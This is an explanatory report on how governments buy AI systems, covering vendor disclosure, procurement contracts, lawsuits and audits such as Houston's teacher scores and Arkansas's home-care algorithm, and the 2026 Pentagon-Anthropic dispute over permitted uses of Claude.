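Legal risk and competition are closely connected, because a document that a company gives to a government may become public under freedom of information law and could end up with a competitor. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor told the researchers, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another did not want to write down the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without a legal department were especially worried about what they could safely disclose.

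Vendors that build on a model such as GPT-4 often do not know what data its developer used. They told the researchers that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer. Some suggested replacing part of the form with a list of common models. This seems a good idea, since an agency that knows the exact model can look up whatever its developer has published.

These reasons explain some gaps in disclosure, but not a missing error rate. A company that fears competitors has good grounds to withhold its prompts or fine-tuning method, and a company that rents a model can't describe data it has never seen. But Eastbrook's vendor could estimate its chatbot's error rate by asking it 200 questions, without knowing how the underlying model was trained, and disclosing the result wouldn't reveal its methods.

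A vendor may withhold a performance figure because it is bad, or may have none because it never ran a test. The FactSheets don't show which is true, and a buyer should worry about both. Vendors also have a commercial reason to be vague, because the registry works as a marketplace. One interviewee valued it for "any exposure, especially for small companies". A vendor that publishes a figure of 79.5 percent may well lose the customer to a rival that claims "high accuracy" without giving a number.

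Not all buyers ask for technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city who spoke to the researchers cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Others wanted to know about training data and bias, but both groups acknowledged that agencies may lack the staff to interpret detailed answers.

### Starting a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the FactSheet by itself to assess a product. They think it works better as the start of a longer conversation. Ravit Dotan, a co-author, makes this the top recommendation in *New research*, TechBetter's summary of the study.

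A buyer can at least use a vague answer to work out what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process". A city could ask who reviews the cases, how many they see in an hour, and how often they overrule the system. If a reviewer sees 120 cases an hour and overrules the system in two of every thousand, the review probably offers little protection.

The interviews give some support to this view. One agency employee described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it did not regard the form as a "gotcha". According to the researchers, the exchange let the two sides improve the system over time. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that disclosure changed a product, but it relies on an interview, and the system was not tested before and after.

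The advice suits an agency that has time and someone who knows which follow-up questions matter. Many small governments have neither, which is partly why they wanted a standard form. The buyer can also enforce little of what a vendor says in conversation, unless the vendor adds its answers to a FactSheet that is part of the contract.

The researchers also attribute the thin answers mainly to the conditions under which vendors write them, rather than to the form. That seems too generous to the form. It could put each question in its own box, ask for the number of test cases and the number of errors, and have vendors tick "not tested" when they have no result. None of this would require vendors to reveal trade secrets. Vendors would still have an incentive to look good, but they would find it harder to give a vague answer when asked for a number.

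### How far the findings reach

The study covers vendors that chose to take part in the coalition. They are probably more willing to disclose than the average vendor, so a sample of all government AI vendors might disclose less. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 50 or fewer people, and their reasons may not apply to a company like Microsoft. The researchers recruited partly through the coalition, attended its meetings and worked with its leaders. These ties led to candid interviews, but may also have made the researchers view the coalition's work more favorably.

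The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether vendors disclosed more than they would have without a FactSheet, or whether the same vendors would answer better in private. The sample included public FactSheets and some with restricted access, so comparing their scores would be an easy way to test the claim that publicity makes vendors cautious.

The study also does not test what happens when a contract requires accurate disclosure. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory self-reporting could have many of the same problems. They suggest studying the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and New York City's law on hiring software, which prescribes how auditors measure bias rather than letting the company choose.

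### What a binding duty could change

A contract that makes a vendor vouch for its FactSheet can reward vagueness. Suppose Eastbrook uses an addendum like Washington's with two vendors. Vendor A's FactSheet claims "high accuracy", while Vendor B's claims 88 percent. A year later, the accuracy of both systems has fallen to 80 percent. Vendor B must revise its FactSheet, and the addendum lets the city terminate the contract if the new information makes the system unserviceable. Vendor A can leave its FactSheet unchanged, because it is hard to prove that 80 percent is not "high".

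Washington's addendum partly solves this by separately requiring every vendor to report accuracy to the city. But it doesn't specify which measure to use or set a minimum level, much like the blank accuracy annex in the EU clauses. A buyer could instead reject a FactSheet without numbers before the award, while the vendor is still competing for the contract.

Scoring can have a similar effect. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement recommends up to 75 points for technical quality, including evidence about the system's performance, and 25 for price. A bidder that doesn't address a factor can get zero for it. The price score is the lowest bid divided by the vendor's own bid, times 25, so a vendor that charges 25 percent more than the cheapest bidder gets 20 points and loses five. If the city gave five points to performance evidence, a vendor that left it out would lose the same amount,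 and most vendors would find it cheaper to run a test.

Binding disclosure duties should work best for simple facts, such as whether a product contains an AI model, which is usually much easier to establish than whether its vendor manages bias "effectively". A California Department of General Services contract term requires contractors to notify the state in writing if they provide generative AI they had not previously reported. Washington has a similar clause that lets it halt the use of undisclosed AI that materially affects the work and terminate the contract.

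The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. That would produce more sheets, but the coalition's experience suggests that many would contain little useful information unless the states also set a standard for the answers. Renewal is a good time to apply that standard, because by then the agency can compare the vendor's figures with its own records.

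Researchers could use contracts in Washington, D.C., to test whether vendors disclose more when a FactSheet is part of a binding contract. Some vendors may have one FactSheet in the coalition's registry and another attached to a District contract for the same product. Researchers could score both on the same rubric and check whether error rates missing from the registry version appear in the contract version. They would also need the dates of the tests, since a vendor might have measured its system for the first time between the two.

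## What public buyers report about negotiating with AI vendors

When a vendor leaves a question blank, the buyer can press for an answer, accept the blank or buy from someone else. The signed contract doesn't show which the buyer did, or why a clause in the city's template is missing from the final text, so researchers have asked public buyers.

### Whom the researchers asked

The most detailed account comes from Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They started with their own professional contacts and invited eight US cities, seven of which agreed. Most of the interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments. The sample leans toward large cities and includes no vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues later interviewed vendors for their FactSheet study.

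*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024) covers English local government and draws on interviews with 29 people from 19 organizations and a workshop with 17 participants. It was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The interviewees included vendors, regulators and academics as well as public officials, and the paper often attributes a complaint only to "stakeholders".

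The main source on the US federal government is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO staff examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials there and at the Commerce Department. They also read 44 contracts and agreements, so they could check more of what officials said against signed texts than Johnson and colleagues could, who worked mainly from cities' templates and handbooks.

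The evidence from the rest of Europe is thinner. CHI 2026 map's *It's Just a Wild, Wild West* (2026) reviews an interview study by Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh. A secondhand summary of the same title on OwnYourAI's commercial website lists the study's 16 interviewees, who worked in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and several other countries. Only three worked for a ministry or city administration, and many of the others were consultants or researchers. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that helps governments with purchasing, drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025).

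Interviews like these can explain how a clause gets lost, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. Johnson and colleagues asked employees about their main "pain points". Suppose an employee has handled 40 purchases, and the vendor refused to disclose an error rate in two of them. She will naturally talk about those two. The researchers learn what the vendor said and how the city responded, but not that the other 38 purchases went smoothly.

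### Purchases that nobody negotiates

Cities never negotiate many clauses because they make small purchases on the vendor's terms. In the US study, an IT director said that departments could buy tools below the cost threshold without the IT office knowing. One employee told the researchers that the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had.

The same IT director recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that had no proper way to get consent for collecting data. The tool could have exposed residents' information, which the vendor could then have used to improve its models. Another city is stricter and sends anything involving a company, even a donation, through a central review.

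OwnYourAI reports that some public bodies in Europe often keep pilot projects below the procurement threshold, apparently to avoid the full procedure, and that these pilots can continue indefinitely without a proper evaluation or a plan for ending them.

Larger purchases can also bypass negotiation, through piggybacking or, in one federal case, through the agency's choice to use an existing contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help plan how to reduce damage from future disasters. Officials told GAO that negotiating a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could include, so they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

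English councils often buy through central government frameworks. Both buyers and vendors told Machirori and Studman that these frameworks gave no obvious assurance that anyone had vetted the products. The frameworks also tend to have high minimum contract values, which exclude smaller vendors. A council can therefore have fewer vendors to choose from and still have to check their products itself.

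Vendors can also add AI after a contract is in place. Six of the US city employees described struggling to turn off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities depended on. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not required. Machirori and Studman excluded upgrades to existing products from their study, so it doesn't show whether English councils have the same problem.

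Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI without a formal competition. That may well be true, but their 19 interviews can't establish it, and the share depends on whether a $20 subscription counts as much as a $2 million police system. Contract records, such as the state AI contracts analyzed in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026), are better for counting. But they leave out free tools that employees use without a contract, and when a clause is missing, they don't show whether the buyer asked for it.

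Three of the seven cities responded by creating an AI review that sits outside the formal purchasing process and can cover free and cheap tools. One city built the review into the online system its staff already used for purchases, so an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI. In cities where departments buy on their own, reviewers have to rely on colleagues to come to them.

### What vendors refused

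City employees told Johnson and colleagues that there were some "good vendors", but that many more would not provide basic information or change their terms. Three had asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex, and didn't get them. Two could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. Vendors often justified these refusals by claiming that the information was their intellectual property. People in England reported the same response when they asked how a system worked.

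This is some evidence against the prediction that vendors will readily accept clauses that cost them little. A vendor knows whether it trains on customers' data and could say so in one sentence, but the answer might lose it the sale or commit it to a practice it wants to be free to change. The accuracy figures are less clear evidence, because some vendors may never have measured them.

All three of the larger studies report problems over data. Three city employees said vendors had refused to hand over data collected on residents or staff. In England, councils that supplied data for developing a system did not always realize they might not get the data back, or might later have to pay for insights drawn from it. FEMA bought a system that assesses disaster damage from images but did not secure certain data rights when it awarded the contract. Its officials could not share the system's results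 with other federal and state agencies, although they considered this sharing important for disaster recovery. The Amsterdam and EU clauses deal with ownership of such data before the work starts, when the buyer can still choose another vendor.

### What buyers did not ask

Buyers are sometimes responsible for missing clauses. An employee of one US city that bought a chatbot said the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Other cities asked technical questions but could not use the replies. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, without knowing what value would be good enough.

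Officials at all five federal agencies told GAO that they had too little access to specialists, although federal agencies have more of them than most cities do. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying software to support decisions on benefits struggled to write criteria for comparing bids. Experts in English councils complained that colleagues consulted them too late or not at all. Australia's government puts guidance on buying AI into the online marketplace where agencies shop, but the country has the same problem, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

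Some vendors also have reason to want better-informed buyers. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* quotes a paper by UK regulators in which vendors complained that competitors won contracts by reporting whichever performance measure made them look best. In March 2026, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, held a workshop for vendors and procurement staff on the difficulty of buying AI. It reports that questions about liability, data ownership and changes in a model's performance go unanswered in talks with vendors every day.

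More expertise would help with these problems but would not have solved the earlier ones, because several of the city employees knew exactly what to ask and still got no answer.

### Buyers that got their way

The clearest refusal by a buyer in the seven-city study came from an IT director whose city council had made AI reviews mandatory. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was not acceptable under city policy, so she decided against the purchase. She valued the policy because it gave her leverage over her own colleagues as well as over vendors.

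In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This fits Sanchez-Graells's argument that a purchasing office has to police its own organization as well as the vendor. It also gives some support to Hickok and Hu's proposal that a higher authority should make the rules mandatory, although one refusal is weak evidence. In the earlier example of fifty cities, the outcome depended on the share that would refuse to buy. These interviews suggest that this share depends partly on whether the person who sees the problem has the authority to stop the purchase.

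Another city stopped paying for Zoom, the video meeting service, because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. But a city can't easily do this with software that runs its daily work. Johnson and colleagues emphasize this problem less than Machirori and Studman, whose interviewees described a market with a few powerful vendors, unfair clauses and long contracts that were hard to leave. VNG, the Dutch municipalities' association, also wants strong management of suppliers and good purchasing terms to avoid dependence on large companies. The two explanations are compatible, since the authority to reject a vendor does little to help an official who has no alternative.

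Federal agencies have more room to refuse because of their size, at least on price. Vendors proposed charging the Army around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting software in a new combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army turned them down and is looking for a cheaper way to license the software.

A large buyer does not automatically have leverage over AI vendors. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a military AI program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts did not clearly define. They have since added more specific AI requirements, including ones for model performance, to follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger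 commitments, so they still had alternatives when negotiating the important terms.

None of these cases shows that a clause made an AI system behave better. The IT director kept a product out of her city, but the vendor could still sell it elsewhere. Maven's officials improved their contracts, but GAO gives no test results from before and after the changes. In the closest case, a vendor of autonomous drones told a city about the technology's limits, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of settings where they were less accurate. The drones probably made fewer mistakes as a result, even if the vendor never changed their software.

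### Who checks the system after signing

The city employees disagreed about whose job it is to monitor an AI system. Seven thought the vendor should do it. Four had evaluated systems themselves, in some cases because nobody else would. One of them worked in a city that used gunshot detection software. The vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so she and her colleagues had to invent their own metrics.

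Johnson and colleagues think governments should do most of this work, because a company has little reason to report results that make its product look bad. English interviewees also worried about vendors that "mark their own homework", but said councils lacked the knowledge to do the work themselves. A contract can divide the work more sensibly by requiring the vendor to provide access and records and letting the buyer choose the test. *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide from the UK's Local Government Association, which represents councils, says purchasing staff need more help writing clauses that let them track a product's actual impact.

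Local government staff told Machirori and Studman that they had no clear way to get redress if a system didn't work as intended. Workshop participants wanted to know how the data protection and equality regulators would help councils get compensation. Some of the US employees were frustrated at having to bargain for basic assurances about residents' data, which they thought should be a minimum requirement for selling to anyone. These complaints, from people who have tried to use contracts, support the case for an outside enforcer.

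Central testing could reduce the burden on individual buyers. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and repeatedly runs the same tests on the leading models. Officials told GAO that they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. Chile's national digital agency has built a test environment for checking vendors' claims before full deployment. But Open Contracting Partnership found that central offices increasingly negotiate licenses while still leaving each agency to decide how to use the tools. A chatbot that passes a general test may do badly on one agency's questions, and the central office may never hear about it.

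Agencies can also lose what they learn. GAO examined AI purchases at four agencies and found that none required staff to write down lessons from buying AI. All four agreed to change this. GAO also reports that all five agencies it covered had trouble with six matters, including testing and contract terms. This unanimity is partly a result of GAO's method, because it chose problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the rest.

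FEMA officials noticed that the agency's damage assessment model had trouble telling different types of homes apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor suggestions for improving the model's accuracy but kept no record of them. FEMA has since extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere in the agency who use the same contract may have to discover the problem for themselves.

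## Records requests, lawsuits and government audits

Interviews show what buyers remember asking for, while records requests, lawsuits and audits oblige a government to produce the documents it has. Governments have often had very little documentation for AI systems.

### Forty-two requests

Law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose work both sides of the debate over clauses cite, filed 42 open-records requests in 23 US states for their 2018 paper *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*. The requests covered six programs that make predictions for courts, police forces, child welfare agencies and schools. To learn what policy choices each program contained and whether it worked, they asked for documents such as contracts, descriptions of the algorithm and validation studies.

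Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers built it. Kuehnert and colleagues summarize the general result as a consistent lack of access to basic facts, such as what data a system was trained on or which inputs it used.

Brauneis and Goodman often couldn't get information because nobody in government had written it down, or because the agency had never insisted that the contractor hand it over. These were bigger obstacles than trade secrecy, which they and most other people had expected to be the main one. Several courts also used a pretrial risk score under agreements with the foundation behind it that barred them from releasing information about the tool.

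The professors did not calculate how many of the 42 requests a better contract would have answered. It must be fewer than 42, because no clause would have helped where courts were exempt from records laws or agencies did not reply. In the remaining cases, the contract matters a lot because a records law generally covers documents that an agency holds or has a right to obtain. A resident can request a vendor's test report from the city if the vendor must provide it to the city, but if the report stays with the vendor, the city can truthfully answer that it has nothing to release.

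Later research has focused more on records that agencies do hold. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov, 2022) analyzed records laws and court decisions on "smart city" technology such as license plate readers and gunshot detectors. It found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, even in states that define public records broadly. A disclosure clause does not help here, because the city already has the document and chooses to withhold it.

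*Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that agencies consider a vendor's commitment to openness alongside its price and make contracts conditional on sharing data. That would weaken the vendor's objections to disclosure, though a police department could still claim its own exemption.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the program scored teachers by comparing their students' progress on standardized tests with the statewide average. A teacher's index was this score divided by its standard error, and teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories.

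A small error could therefore change a teacher's category. With a standard error of 1.2, a teacher who scored −2.38 would have an index of −1.98 and be in the second-lowest category, but a score of −2.42 would give her an index of −2.02 and put her in the lowest. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over three school years, between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left each year.

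The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. SAS treated its software and method as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. When the teachers' union requested them, in the lawsuit and under Texas's public information law, the district replied that they were not in its "custody, control, or possession". Brauneis and Goodman repeatedly encountered the same problem, but in this case people's jobs were at stake.

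The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake. It told teachers that changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' ratings.

In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the union's claim that the district had denied teachers a fair process. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. They had been entitled to test their urine samples themselves, but the samples had been destroyed. He thought teachers likewise had to be able to check their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency must give up the policy, and the company may keep its secret.

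He dismissed the union's other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and courts in Florida and Tennessee had already upheld similar ratings. Tennessee's ratings came from another SAS product. The ruling therefore pressured the district to use scores that teachers could check, but it didn't pressure SAS to make the scores more accurate.

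The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The American Federation of Teachers, the Houston union's national parent, said the settlement ended the use of such scores to fire teachers because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The union had won, so it had reason to put the result strongly. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, before the ruling, but the lawsuit began in 2014 and may have influenced that decision.

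An ordinary audit clause would have let the district check the scores, but it would probably not have satisfied the judge, who wanted teachers to be able to check their own scores themselves. The union's expert had much more access to the code than a teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The contract would have had to give a teacher's expert, under a duty of secrecy, the equations, the code, the decision rules and the test data for everyone in the comparison, so that the expert could rerun her score. It should also have fixed a price for correcting mistakes. SAS might well have refused such terms, but the district would have found that out before it tied anyone's job to the scores.

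### A coding error in Arkansas

Nobody could tell whether the Houston scores were wrong. In Arkansas, lawyers found the mistake.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would get, a decision nurses had previously made. Many people lost hours, and some sued. The litigation revealed two errors, which Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. The outside company that put the algorithm into software had used a version that did not account for diabetes, and cerebral palsy was coded incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. A state judge blocked the system in 2018 because Arkansas had not properly notified the public of the change.

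Arkansas needed a different clause from Houston's. The academic researchers who designed the algorithm could explain what it was supposed to do, but the fault was in the software. The state could have required the company to pass an acceptance test before launch. Staff would have used the written method to work out the correct hours for, say, 200 sample patients, then compared them with the software's results. If the sample had included people with diabetes and cerebral palsy, the test would very likely have caught both errors.

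### Trade secrets in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025, that a company cannot settle a dispute over an explanation simply by claiming that its method is a trade secret.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She asked how the rating had been calculated. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

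If the company believes part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets in advance.

The dispute was between a person and a private company, but public bodies have the same duty when they make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If Eastbrook were in the EU and let software refuse housing benefit by itself, the city would owe the applicant the explanation. The city would also have to supply any disputed information to the authority, and it can't supply what only its vendor has. A contract could deal with both problems:

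> When a resident contests a decision, the Vendor shall within ten working days give the City the data the system used, the main reasons for the result, and a change in the data that would have led to a different result. If the Vendor considers any necessary information secret, it shall give that information to the competent authority or court on request.

The EU's model clauses fit the ruling poorly, because the 2025 version no longer requires vendors to help identify such a change. That version came out six days after the judgment, so the drafters probably didn't have time to react, but a buyer who copies the clauses today should restore the 2023 wording.

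### What national auditors found

Lawsuits cover only systems that have harmed someone who could afford to sue, while auditors can choose what to examine, including systems that nobody has complained about.

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that the government algorithms it examined could be analyzed and were not black boxes. It also warned that the government could become dependent on suppliers. When the Court asked for proof that one algorithm met the relevant standards, the responsible minister had no information on its quality and referred the Court to the supplier.

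The following year the auditors assessed nine algorithms at nine public bodies against a set of basic requirements. They chose both simple and complex systems that were in current use and had a large effect on the public or a high risk of misuse. Three passed and six failed, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Because the auditors deliberately chose risky systems, the failure rate is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general.

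Two of the worst results came from the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data, which had outside parties develop and manage their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office used its algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not independently verify that the algorithm judged them correctly. If the software rejected more photographs of people with dark skin, for example, the office might not have known. A right to test the software on its own set of photographs and count the rejections for each group would have let the office find out.

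The Netherlands Court of Audit advised ministers to document their agreements with suppliers and continuously monitor whether the suppliers keep them. This is the first of four sets of conclusions in the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, ahead of those on IT controls and bias. The audit also found problems that contract terms would not have solved. Six of the nine audited bodies did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and the police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen.

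The state secretary for digitization promised to act. The police and the migration service were less cooperative, and *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) describes their response as particularly worrying. In a later letter to the Dutch Senate, the court noted that it had raised the issue of protecting algorithms and their data in 2022 and again in a 2024 study of border controls. Its May 2026 report on the justice ministry has a chapter on another police algorithm, iTrechter (Netherlands Court of Audit).

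The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organizations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) and counted 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organizations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 percent, or about 22 systems, were in the public algorithm register. The auditors also concluded that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. That incentive affects contracts too, because a buyer who calls a system low risk will naturally choose the light version of the EU clauses, which has no audit article.

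In the United States, GAO looked more closely at purchasing in its 2026 audit. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements dated from September 2018 to February 2025, all before OMB's current memorandum on buying AI, so they cannot show whether the memorandum's rules work. They do show what happened without such rules. For example, the Maven program's early contracts were poorly defined. Officials working on veterans' benefits found their department's standard security terms outdated and had to develop new ones. Staff at all five agencies GAO covered said that contract terms already vetted by other agencies would help them.

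None of these audits tested whether a vendor had complied with an AI clause. Auditors in Amsterdam and the UK looked mainly at public bodies' own controls and records. The New York City Comptroller came closest in 2025 by comparing a consulting firm's work with its contracts, but those contracts required planning documents, not an AI system that met a standard.

### Leaving instead of enforcing

Governments have stopped using AI systems that disappointed them. Houston dropped SAS, and New York City shut down its chatbot. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. GAO reports that the department retired the software in January 2023, before regular use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. By February 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had retired its damage assessment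 system and its planning tool.

No buyer in these cases is known to have accused the vendor of breaking an AI clause. Letting a contract expire is easier, because the buyer doesn't have to prove anything. Ending it for breach requires a clause, evidence and usually a lawyer, and the vendor will probably contest the claim. But a vendor whose contract is left to expire may never learn which fault it should have fixed.

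No well-documented case is known of a public buyer using a contractual audit right, withholding payment or terminating a contract because a vendor breached an AI term. The closest example with a full public record concerns welfare software and call centers in Indiana, which involved automation but not AI.

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernize how it handled welfare applications. The contract set performance standards, including some for processing cases on time. Applicants complained of delays and wrongly lost benefits, and in 2009 the state demanded a plan to correct the problems. That October, still dissatisfied, it announced it was ending the contract. The state and IBM sued each other in 2010.

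The first trial judge ruled in 2012 that IBM had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify termination. The Indiana Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, holding that IBM's failures, taken together, affected the contract's essential purpose. In 2019 it upheld another trial judge's damages award, which left IBM owing the state about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM.

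Indiana could win because IBM had measurably missed standards in the contract. But the final judgment came almost ten years after the termination, and much of the argument was over the word "material". Washington, DC tries to avoid that argument in its AI addendum, which declares any failure to comply a material breach. OMB's label, "material to eligibility and payment", serves a similar purpose. A city could not sensibly spend ten years in court over a $200,000 chatbot contract. It needs remedies it can use without a judge, such as suspending the service or withholding a payment until the system passes a test.

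### Why so few cases are public

The lack of known cases could mean that vendors nearly always comply, that buyers rarely notice breaches, or that buyers settle privately. Many of the clauses are also too new to have produced a dispute.

Suppose vendors breach the AI clause in 100 of 1,000 contracts. If buyers detect one breach in five and send a formal notice about half of those, they send ten notices. If vendors then repair eight of the faults, two disputes remain, and perhaps one reaches a court or a newspaper. If vendors breach only ten contracts, buyers detecting and reporting breaches at the same rates find two and send one notice. The vendor probably repairs the fault, and the public hears nothing. One public case or none is therefore compatible with either 100 breaches or ten.

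The eight repairs in the first example would be the clauses' greatest success, but the public would hear little about them. A vendor doesn't want to publicize that it received a notice to cure, and a city whose problem has been fixed has no reason to publish one. The rarity of public enforcement is therefore poor evidence that the clauses fail. A researcher could look for unpublicized cases by sending agencies new records requests for notices to cure, test results from before and after a repair, and contractual audit reports.

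It is harder to argue that vendors comply because they fear enforcement. However strict a clause is, a vendor will fear a penalty only if it thinks the buyer might discover the breach, and the buyers in these cases often could not. Houston never checked a score, and the Dutch identity office had no way to test its own photo software.

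## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to remove terms from a contract, whereas most of the buyers described so far wanted to add them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business and from every company that supplies the military.

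### The contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, most of which neither side disputes. In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

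Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy, allowing the military to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the two uses above. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and no official recorded a concern that the limits made the company a security risk.

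The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the limits.

In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every department contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". Anthropic was therefore objecting to a standard clause, which the Pentagon could not waive for one vendor without weakening it for the rest.

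### From a negotiation to a blacklist

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December to March. They stayed polite in their private messages while both sides argued in the press.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the first implied that it was a danger.

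Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this prohibited a caterer on a naval base from using Claude for its bookkeeping.

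Soon afterward, the General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, its shared platform, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum from Michael dated the day before. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

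### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the case about the law that lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. She suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms.

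Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

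The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war.

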